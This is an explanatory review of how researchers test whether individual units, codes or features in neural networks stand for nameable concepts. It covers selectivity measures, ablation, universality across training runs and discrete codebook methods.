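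A small average error can therefore hide a large error in a few cases, which is the problem with the fox. Suppose the two parts are the front and back halves of an animal in a photograph, and either half is enough to identify a dog in 90% of the pictures. In the other 10%, taken at dusk, each half leaves an even chance of dog or fox. The redundancy error is 0.1 bits, and if Bob's latent mediates perfectly, the theorem limits the uncertainty about "dog" given Bob's latent to 0.2 bits. Even if Bob's latent contains nothing that distinguishes dogs from foxes at dusk, the uncertainty is only 0.1 bits, which is within that limit.

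The assumptions are demanding too. Alice and Bob have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. A network with an infrared camera might make different predictions from ours. Wentworth and Lorell also note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one has to be perfectly readable from each part and explain everything the parts have in common. "Dog" on its own fails this test for the two halves of a photograph, because they also share the animal's coat colour and the lighting. The main theorem still applies to "dog" if we can recognise the dog from either half, but other everyday concepts can't be read from each part. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants, and we can't tell that from either half of the plant.

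The hypothesis also goes beyond what the theorems prove, since it predicts which concepts learners will use. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument for this prediction. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the relationship between the parts, so it should suit a system that can pass on only limited information. It is also the largest summary that can be read from each part, so it should suit a system that must handle missing inputs. As evidence that concepts converge, they cite how quickly children learn words, the human-interpretable structure in neural networks, and the similar representations that separately trained networks form. But many of these networks learned from text and pictures that people made, so some of the similarity may come from the data rather than the world it describes.

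Even if the hypothesis is true, a network may not have one unit per concept. The theorems guarantee that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's whole latent, which may be spread over many units, just as the rotated code for coloured shapes spreads colour over two. A natural concept may also have no name, like the chemical structure in Elhage and colleagues' AlphaFold example. So we have to test each unit to find out what it tracks, even in a network that has learned the same concepts we have.

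## How can one test whether a unit tracks a stable abstraction?

The simplest test is to give the network many labelled inputs and compare the unit's activity with the labels. A unit that stands for "dog" should be active for dogs and inactive for everything else. Its selectivity is how well it does this. Researchers measure selectivity in many ways, which can give completely different results for the same unit.

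### Selectivity and rare concepts

Suppose a concept occurs in 1 input in 1,000, and a unit fires for 90% of its instances and for 1% of everything else. Among 100,000 inputs, the unit fires for 90 of the 100 instances and for 999 of the 99,900 other inputs. Only 90 of its 1,089 firings, or about 8%, are correct. Common measures give this unit very different scores:

| Measure | Meaning | Score |
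|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all inputs on which the unit is right to fire or stay silent | 99% |
| Recall | Share of the concept's instances for which the unit fires | 90% |
| ROC area | Chance that a random instance activates the unit more than a random other input, with ties counted as half | 0.945 |
| Selectivity index | Average activity for the concept minus average activity for everything else, divided by the sum of the two | 0.98 |
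| Precision | Share of firings that are correct | 8% |
| Overlap | Correct firings divided by all inputs that contain the concept, activate the unit or both | 0.08 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.15 |
| Correlation | Correlation between firing and the concept's presence | 0.27 |

A unit that never fired would be 99.9% accurate, which is better than this one. Precision also depends on the test set. If a researcher uses equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept, the same unit's precision rises to 99%.

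In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) studied a network that predicts which chess piece a player will move. Allen trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's activity whether White had too few pieces left to win, which was true of about 6 positions in 10,000. The classifier was 99% accurate, but its F1 score was 0.0014.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. One unit appears to detect monarch butterflies by some measures but not by others. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and its selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the test, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. If the activation threshold is lowered to the point that best separates monarchs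 from other pictures, more than 99% of the pictures above it show something else. Only about 1 in 580 pictures was a monarch, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet's hidden layers that they would call an object detector. At most 8% of the pictures in a class activated any one unit more strongly than every picture outside that class. They think a unit that responds strongly to monarch butterflies is responding to some unknown visual feature that is more common in pictures of monarchs than in other pictures.

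Some smaller networks do learn units that separate one item perfectly from all the others. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, reports that recurrent networks learned distributed codes when they had to recall one item at a time, but local codes when they had to recall sequences. Bowers's explanation is that overlapping patterns become ambiguous when several are active together, as with the red apple and the green pear. AlexNet has to identify only one picture at a time, but it is also far larger than those recurrent networks, and Gale and colleagues accept that size could explain the difference.

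### Which measures to trust

High precision isn't enough to establish a name, because a name that is too general also gets a high score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that fires for pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we name the unit "animal", its precision is perfect, since everything that activates it is an animal. If we name it "dog", its recall is perfect, since every dog activates it. The overlap score identifies the right name: it is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round.)

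Two checks can test the measures used to score how well a name fits a unit. The first removes half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too specific. The second doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates a name that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score both times. Only five of the 18 measures passed: overlap, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Accuracy and ROC area failed, mostly because they work poorly for rare concepts. The common practice of testing a name on a mixture of top-scoring and random inputs also failed.

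Recent studies use both good and bad measures. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), which studies personality-related units in language models, ranks sentences by a unit's activity and calculates average precision, which is close to the area under the precision–recall curve. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies protein models, still uses ROC area, though it also calculates the best score each unit reaches with randomized labels. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, classes a unit as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations occur in Tamil-script passages. Half of the passages were in Tamil script, so an unselective unit would have about ten of its 20 there. The paper warns that this measure doesn't show that a unit serves only one language.

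Even a good measure needs enough data. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) derived a bound on how far a score can be from its true value. By their formula, roughly 1,000 instances of a concept are enough to estimate a unit's recall to within about 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the concept occurs in 1 input in 1,000, collecting that many instances takes about a million random inputs. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate names takes nearly three times as much data, because the more names we try, the more likely one is to score well by luck.

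### The trouble with top examples

Checking only the inputs that activate a unit most is quicker than counting, but it can be badly misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied unit 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Each set suggests a clear meaning for the unit, but someone who saw only one set would not have guessed the other two meanings.

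This unit wasn't unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of the ten sentences that most activated a single unit, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which mix all the units together. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also fills its own region, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ between collections. A convincing pattern among a unit's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit means anything.

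Yan and colleagues check a name by resampling. They draw 100 new test sets at random from the original one, name the unit again each time, and keep just enough of the most frequent names to cover at least 95 of the 100 results. This shows whether a name depends on a few pictures that happened to be in the test set. But every resample of the Quora questions would probably still have suggested songs, so resampling is no substitute for testing on a different kind of input.

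A unit can also have two meanings within a single collection. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) shows an image unit whose top patches fall into two visually distinct groups of similar size. Someone who looked at only a few patches could easily have missed one group. *DUNE* (2026) notes that including more of the top examples covers a wider range of activity and may reveal more of a unit's concepts. But no list of top examples would contain the most informative pictures for the butterfly unit, which were the monarchs that did not activate it.

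### Comparing units with random directions

If random directions look as meaningful as units, there is no special reason to name the units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested this in image networks with a stricter measure. It used pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, it marked the places where the unit's activity was in its top 0.5%, then scored how much the marked area overlapped with the area covered by each of 1,197 concepts. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04.

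That threshold is low. If the unit's area and the concept's area are the same size, they have to share only about 8% of it. Even so, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 91% of names that people had written. This comparison covered only the 194 of 256 units that people had found interpretable.

Bau and colleagues then rotated the layer's code at random, as we did with the coloured shapes. Such a rotation needn't change the network's answers, but it reduced the number of different concepts detected by individual units by 80%. So in this layer, the original units match nameable concepts better than random directions do, and we can't judge from a network's performance whether its units are readable.

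This is the opposite of the BERT result. The layer may partly explain the difference, since the axes matter when a function acts on each unit separately, as in AlexNet. The tests also differ in difficulty, because it is much easier to find something that ten sentences have in common than to match the outline of a lamp across thousands of pictures.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested one unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled pictures of objects. The unit's network, VGG-16, had learned to recognize 365 types of scene, such as airfields and kitchens, without any labels for objects. The unit still had an overlap score of 0.09 with airplanes. On ImageNet, it distinguished airplanes from other things with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its success rates on the two groups.

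This is good evidence that the unit's link to airplanes holds across more than one set of pictures. But balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare airplanes are. They make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about 1 picture in 500. If the unit was equally accurate on pictures with and without airplanes, only about 1% of all the ImageNet pictures that made it fire would show airplanes.

### Removing units

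A selective unit may still have no effect on the output, so the next test is to change the unit's activity and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues expect that if a feature corresponds to a concept, raising or lowering its activity will change the behaviour associated with that concept.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) describes setting single units to zero and measuring how much worse the network became. It compares this with each unit's selectivity index, calculated for the class that activated the unit most. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the two were almost unrelated (correlation 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

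One reply was that overall performance is the wrong thing to measure. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy for each class separately and found that most units matter to a few classes. Units were also more specialized to particular classes than randomly rotated directions were. In 2020 experiments on VGG-16, Bau and colleagues removed the four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

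In this experiment, the researchers chose the units by their effect and looked up the names afterwards. Choosing units by name and predicting their effect is a stronger test of the names. Bau and colleagues did this with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. The name "door" therefore only partly explains what these units do, because their effect also depends on the rest of the scene.

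The selectivity index is also too low for some useful units. Suppose a network sorts pictures into ten classes, four of which are furry animals, and one unit detects fur perfectly. Its average activity is 1 for each furry class and 0 for the rest. Its index is only 0.5, because three of the other nine classes activate it too. We can therefore learn little from studies of class selectivity about units for properties that many classes share.

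Removal tests are also limited because the network learned with the unit in place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) avoided this problem by controlling selectivity during training. They added −α times the average selectivity index to the training objective, so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

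Networks can therefore do without class-selective units, and forcing units to be selective for classes may lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had moved into directions that mix several units, and found that it had mostly disappeared from those as well. But we can't tell from this result whether a particular selective unit is correctly named or whether the network uses it.

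### What if nothing changes?

Removing a unit may have no effect because other units carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model built with readable logical units, one of which distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing that unit barely changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the same distinction over many units. The paper recommends removing the whole direction, which deletes the distinction from all of them at once. It concludes that the unit's firing is good evidence that the model is using the feature, but doesn't show that this unit caused the next word.

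A component's importance can also change when other components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components for a task and then looks for weak components that have become important. A list of important components made while the network is intact can omit these backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree with the usual picture of backups that step in after damage. They removed a signal in graded amounts and measured the response of later components. For 68 of 81 directions, across four language models, the response followed a straight line:

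E = a + γλ

Here λ is the dose, or how much of the signal they removed, and γ is a fixed slope whose sign determines whether the component opposes or reinforces the signal. On this account, a component that seems to compensate for the removal was already opposing the signal beforehand. Under both accounts, a single removal gives only one point on a line, so we need to test several doses to find the slope.

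A large effect can also mislead, because any big enough disturbance harms a network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each removal with a random change of the same size in the same place. It tests whole blocks of an image network, but the control makes as much sense for single units. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more specific comparison. It fixes a group of units at their average activity and measures how much worse the model predicts text in each language. If the name "French" fits a group, fixing that group should mainly worsen predictions of French text.

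### Further training and new starting points

A unit that passes all these tests has the right name in the network as it is now. To call the abstraction stable, we also want to know whether the unit keeps its meaning as training continues, and whether a similar unit appears when someone retrains the network from different random weights.

Comparing two training runs is difficult because unit 417 in one network has no special relation to unit 417 in the other. Researchers match units by what activates them. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through five copies of the language model GPT-2 that differed in their random starting weights. For each unit i in the first copy, they found the most strongly correlated unit in each of the others. Some of that correlation would arise even if the units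 had no special role, so they subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other network's layers:

excess<sub>i</sub> = average over networks m of (max<sub>j</sub> r<sub>ij</sub> − max<sub>j</sub> r′<sub>ij</sub>)

Here r<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation with unit j of network m, and r′<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation with rotated unit j. If a unit's best matches average 0.8 and its best rotated matches average 0.25, the excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues counted a unit as universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 units (just over 1%) passed in the medium-sized GPT-2, and about 4% passed in the small version. The units that passed usually had clear interpretations, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma or when the text is medical.

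Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five small GPT-2 models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. They called a unit universal if it had counterparts in the other models. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. This is encouraging, but a unit could in principle remain universal while its meaning changed from "dog" to "pet", if it then matched a new counterpart. To rule that out, we would compare the unit's responses to the same inputs before and after.

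The largest study of this kind so far suggests that the share of reproducible units falls as networks grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They matched two units if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matched units grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share is about 40% as large. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

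Matched units also became more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for space. In their account, the most useful features each occupy a unit almost alone in every network, while less useful features share units in ways that differ between networks. Larger ordinary networks would then contain more units worth naming, but those units would make up a smaller share of the network.

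A match between units in two networks doesn't establish what those units stand for. Two networks trained on the same pictures can both mistake foxes at dusk for dogs, and their "dog" units would still match. Two units can also correlate highly over millions of tokens but respond differently to rare inputs, which have little influence on the correlation. The lack of a match doesn't make a name wrong, since a network can have a good "dog" unit that no other network shares, but it does mean that someone has to check the names again after retraining. Researchers apply the same kind of matching to the features of sparse autoencoders.

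### Extra tests for attractor units

For an attractor unit, we also have to find out which starting states lead to its attractor. We can test the size of this basin by starting the network near the attractor, with a few units wrong or missing, and counting how often it returns.

If the eight-unit Hopfield network that stores patterns A, B and C starts in pattern A with only the fourth unit wrong, the fourth and fifth units are unstable. Updating the fourth first returns the network to A, but updating the fifth first takes it to the majority mixture, where it stays. Whichever unit of A is wrong, one other unit is also unstable, and updating that one first leads to one of the mixtures. With a random update order, the network therefore recovers from a single error only half the time. Pattern A is an attractor, but someone who checked only that it was stable would overestimate how reliably the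 network recognizes it. Zemel and Mozer similarly tested their network by removing features from its inputs.

A boundary test uses inputs that lie between two concepts. We can gradually blend a dog into a fox, record where the network switches from one attractor to the other, and compare that point with where people switch. Zemel and Mozer ran a boundary test with blended faces, but they didn't compare the network's choice with people's.

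The same test applies to graded units. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a hand-built reading model with one unit for each of about 30,000 words. The DOG unit responds to about 50 words, including LOG, FOG and JOG, but most strongly to DOG. If these words are all equally common, an observer who treats any response as a sign of DOG will be wrong about 49 times in 50, far more often than one who waits until the word units have competed and the DOG unit is the most active. A claim about what this unit stands for therefore has to include the threshold for counting a response.

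A drift test records which attractor each of a fixed set of inputs reaches, then repeats this after more training. It should follow the inputs as well as the attractors' centres, because a basin can change while its centre does not move. This happened when Zemel and Mozer strengthened LEG by hand and DEG changed basins. Nandan and colleagues made a related measurement during real training, but on ordinary units, which have no basins. It also matters which inputs move. If 50 of 1,000 test pictures change attractor, the drift is 5%, but it is much more serious if all 50 are foxes than if they are spread across many categories.

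### A protocol for one unit

Suppose someone claims that a unit stands for "dog". The tests above suggest the following protocol, with the pass marks set before the results are in:

1. State the claim in full: the concept, the kinds of input it covers, and the activity that counts as firing. Test it on inputs that played no part in choosing the name.
2. Report precision and recall at the rate at which dogs occur in actual use, along with overlap, F1 or correlation. Give the number of dogs in the test, since a score based on ten dogs means little.
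3. Look at inputs from the whole range of activity, including dogs that leave the unit silent.
4. Try more general and more specific names, such as "pet" and "brown dog", and use near misses such as wolves and foxes at dusk. If another name fits better, adopt it and start again with new inputs.
5. Repeat the test on a collection from a different source.
6. Give random directions and randomized labels the same chance to earn a name. The unit should do clearly better.
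7. Predict what will happen when the unit's activity goes up or down, then change it by several amounts. Compare the results with random changes of the same size. If nothing happens, remove likely backups as well before concluding that the network doesn't use the information.
8. For an attractor unit, measure how much damage to a dog picture the network can correct, and where the boundary with neighbouring concepts lies.
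9. Repeat the main tests after any further training, and look for a matching unit in a network trained from a different start. A unit without a match can keep its name, but only in the network where it passed.

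## Do discrete units become nameable when nobody names them?

A designer can restrict a layer to a finite set of states without deciding what any state means. If the states come to represent familiar concepts during training, someone can then name each one just by looking at what activates it. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) tried this with transformers in *Codebook Features*.

### Replacing activity with a few codes

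Tamkin and colleagues insert a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors called codes, into each layer. For every token of text, the codebook then works in three steps:

1. It compares the layer's activity a with every code c<sub>i</sub>, using the cosine similarity a·c<sub>i</sub> / (|a||c<sub>i</sub>|). This depends on the directions of the two vectors but not on their lengths.
2. It keeps the k most similar codes and drops the rest.
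3. It adds up the k codes and passes on the sum in place of a.

Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activity is (3, 1). Their similarities to the activity are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. If k is 1, the next layer receives (1, 0), and if k is 2, it receives (2, 1). An activity of (6, 2) gives the same results, so the strength of the original activity is lost. This loss is deliberate, and each code is either on or off, because a network with graded units could carry extra information in weak activity that an observer overlooks.

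Using discrete codes severely limits the information a layer can carry. A layer of 1,024 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16,384 bits, while a choice of 8 codes from 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits. That still allows more than 10<sup>27</sup> combinations, which is too many to list, so someone reading the layer has to rely on each code having its own meaning.

Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebooks into a trained model and continue training, so that the model adapts to them. In a 24-layer model of Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy was about 46% when they trained the whole model with the codebooks, but 31% when they trained only the codebooks. Because the model has to adapt, the codes describe the retrained network rather than the original.

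The network with codebooks is somewhat less accurate. With eight codes at each attention head, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9% in a one-layer model of children's stories, and from 50.5% to 46.7% in the Wikipedia model. The Wikipedia model has 410 million parameters, and replacing it with a 160-million-parameter model would lower accuracy by about as much. The codebooks also slowed text generation by 35% to 69%.

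### What the codes stood for

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes match the right things by using data whose hidden structure they knew. They generated random walks among 100 numbered states, with ten permitted moves from each state, and trained small transformers to predict the walks one digit at a time. A model has to learn that the digits 1, 8, 0, 0 mean state 18 followed by state 00.

Many codes came to stand for a single state, or for a state together with the first digit of the next state. There are 686 such state-digit combinations, far more than the 128 neurons in each feed-forward layer (a layer that processes each token separately). When a state's code was on, the network was in that state 97.1% of the time, on average. For the best single neuron for each state, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases, the figure was 70.5%.

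The codes also had the effects their names suggested. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one combination of state and digit with those for another, the model's predictions nearly matched its usual predictions for the new combination. They had to replace codes in several layers at once because the network stored the information in all of them.

These clean results come from the strictest model, which kept one code at every attention head and every feed-forward layer. Of the moves it generated, 63.7% were permitted, compared with 96.8% for the same network without codebooks. Keeping 128 codes raised the figure to 95.8%, but the network's state at each layer was then a combination of 128 codes.

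Even in the strict model, some codes had no obvious name. In later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states tended to have similar next moves. Such a code stands for something like "states from which the walk is likely to continue in this way", which is a useful category for predicting moves but not one people have a word for. Other codes fired in no pattern the researchers could find.

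Tamkin and colleagues give no count of interpretable codes for the language models, but they report that most were comprehensible in single-layer models and many were not in larger ones. Their examples include codes for months, names beginning with B and negative emotions. In the children's stories, a code for fighting could fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. On simple patterns such as years, the codes had over 30% higher precision than neurons, but Tamkin and colleagues had picked codes that already looked readable, which gave the codes some advantage.

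### Steering with codes

Tamkin and colleagues also looked for codes that stayed on through most of a passage about one topic. They then switched these codes on while the Wikipedia model was writing and counted how many of its texts mentioned the topic:

| Topic | No change | One code swapped in at each chosen head | All eight codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
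| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

This is good evidence that the codes affect what the model writes about, but not that there is one unit per topic, since the middle column required 18 codes for football and 12 for films, spread over many attention heads. For the last column, the researchers inserted eight copies of the same code, which never happens in normal use because the codebook selects eight different ones. By the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, we can learn less from that column about a code's usual role, even though its numbers are more impressive.

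### Later codebooks

In their 2026 survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues still call the behaviour of codebook features at larger scale an open question. Later work has mostly used codebooks to analyse models. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026), for example, trains a codebook to reconstruct a language model's activity without changing the model. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the model never computes with the codes, so they don't meet the nativeness condition.

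*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) measures how well codes match the labels people have given to texts, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. On average, 60% to 76% of the tokens assigned to a code came from texts with the same label. Chance would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four. Such codes are difficult to name. For example, the word "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one. In the first code, 91% of the tokens came from negative reviews, and in the second, 97% came from positive ones. Someone who saw only the word would have named both codes "entertainment" and missed the difference in sentiment.

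Researchers can also impose discrete states on a network that has none. Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, sorted the activity of ordinary image classifiers into as many as 1,000 clusters per layer and called each cluster a symbol. They used only these symbols to guess which of 78 classes a picture belonged to. In one network, they were right about 22% of the time using the first layer they analysed and 80% using the last, compared with about 1% by chance. Symbols specific to one class were rare in early layers and more common in late ones. So the categories people had supplied as training labels were easiest to find near the output, and the network formed them without discrete units.

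### A mild push towards discreteness

A network can also learn nearly discrete states if training merely favours them. Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017), in *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, built a network that represents each word by choosing one of 100 symbols and placing it in one of 20 roles. The symbols and roles have no meaning before training. The network makes each choice by giving every option a weight between 0 and 1, and training adds a small penalty for weights a<sub>i</sub> that don't single out one option:

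Q(a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>²(1 − a<sub>i</sub>)² + (Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub>² − 1)²

With two options, the penalty is 0 for the weights (1, 0) and 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375 for the weights (0.5, 0.5). Nothing forces the choice to be discrete after training.

The network learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages by marking the stretch of text that contained the answer. Nobody gave it any grammatical labels, but some of its roles resembled grammatical categories:

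- **Role 9** resembled determiners, such as "the" and "its". Of the words that activated it strongly, 96% were determiners, and it was active for 70% of the occurrences of "a", "an" and "the".
- **Role 17** resembled predicates. Of the words assigned to it, 82% were verbs or adjectives, but only 4% of verbs were assigned to it.
- **Role 10** resembled the plural. A single threshold separated every occurrence of "areas" from every occurrence of "area".

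By the previous section's standards, "determiner" is a reasonable name for role 9, but "predicate" is a poor name for role 17, because a reader would expect the role to be active for all verbs and it is inactive for 96% of them. The evidence for the plural is a case study of one noun, with some support from pronouns such as "he" and "they".

Palangi and colleagues say that the interpretability doesn't reduce performance. On the test questions, their network gave exactly the right answer 66.6% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the standard network it was based on. But the network they tested for this comparison had 600 symbols and 100 roles, while the one they interpreted had 100 symbols and 20 roles. To find out how much the penalty contributed to the grammatical roles, we would also need to train the interpreted network without the penalty and compare the roles it learns.

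### Rules between discrete units

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning*, make the links discrete as well. In their network, Modelleyen, a unit is active, inactive or undefined, and a link is present or absent. The main aim is to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

Suppose event Y happens whenever X0 is active and X2 is not. The network can learn this rule in four steps:

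1. Y happens while X0 and X1 are active. The network creates a new unit that links both of them to Y.
2. Y happens while only X0 is active, so the unit drops its link from X1.
3. Y fails to happen while X0, X2 and X3 are active. The unit adds X2 and X3 as possible reasons.
4. A later observation rules out X3, and the unit drops it.

The remaining rule is "Y if X0 and not X2", which anyone can read. The network comes close to satisfying the fifth premise of the transparency argument, that knowledge lies in readable links between named units. But the names come from the designers, who chose and supplied the observations X0 and X2. The units that the network creates stand for rules, which we can read only because we already know what their inputs mean.

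Erden and Faltings describe these representations as human-comprehensible, but they support the claim with examples and don't test whether people can use the representations. The representations may also be hard to keep readable as the network grows. Rules can depend on chains of other rules, and Erden and Faltings say that large observation spaces lead to overly complex models. Their extension for images first converts each picture into a graph of features such as edges, so the designers choose the vocabulary there too.

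### Codes that agents invent

Human text is full of human categories, so it isn't surprising that a language model's codes match some of them. A harder test is to let two artificial agents invent their own signals. Each signal is discrete by design, and the agents get a reward only for completing a task together.

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave one agent an object with a colour, a shape and a style. A second agent had to find out two of these properties by asking questions. Each property had four possible values, so there were 64 possible objects. When each agent had 64 symbols to choose from, the pair learned the task almost perfectly in training, but people couldn't interpret their code. With that many symbols, the answering agent didn't need to describe an object by its separate properties.

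The code became readable only after the researchers restricted it. They allowed three symbols for questions and four for answers, and erased the answering agent's memory between questions. The question symbols then came to stand for colour, shape and style. But four answer symbols had to cover twelve values, so the same symbol could mean a colour after one question and a shape after another. People could read this code, but it wasn't local, because they needed to know the question to interpret the answer.

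Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How Agents See Things*, studied a game in which one agent sends a symbol to tell another which of two pictures to choose. The agents succeeded and developed very similar internal representations, but those representations didn't capture what kinds of object the pictures showed. The agents could even play the game with images of random noise. Two networks can therefore agree on a discrete code that has little to do with human concepts.

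More recent agents can have an internal codebook. One such design, described in *VQEL* (2025), replaces codes that fall out of use so that the agent doesn't rely on only a few. This keeps the signals varied, but it doesn't connect them to human words. In an earlier version of the picture game, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017) made the symbols easier to understand by having the sender also learn to label pictures with ordinary words supplied by people.

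### Is it sparsity or discreteness?

Codebook features make a layer both discrete and sparse, since only a few codes are active at once. To separate their effects, we need a comparison in which only one changes.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, made such a comparison with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Features in both normally fire with varying strength. One feature fired strongly inside the documentation of Python programs but weakly in many unrelated contexts. Quirke and colleagues kept the number of active features the same but forced each feature's value to be 0 or 1. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge where the feature would fire.

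In a small language model, the on-off features scored at least as well as the graded ones when every feature counted equally, but often scored worse when features were weighted by how often they fired. Some on-off features fired extremely often and had no clear meaning, including one that fired on more than half of all tokens. No graded feature fired on more than 10% of tokens.

Weighting features by how often they fire can change the average score substantially. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.5% of tokens and score 0.9, and one feature fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90, but the weighted average is about 0.70. Someone reading the features active on each token would see the low-scoring one on half of the tokens.

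Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once hidden in weak activity had moved into these frequent features. They also found that the on-off versions did more damage to the model's predictions, and they don't recommend them for most purposes. In a larger model, the on-off features scored higher on both averages, with a weighted score of 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests, but this was a single training run. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its on-off autoencoder found more interpretable features than any method it was compared with. But its training objective also differs, discouraging features from overlapping across many inputs, so discreteness may not be the reason.

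Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, making networks sparse while leaving their activity graded. They trained models to predict Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do it. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many links as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

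The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 links to the rest of the model, and nine of them are used for this task.

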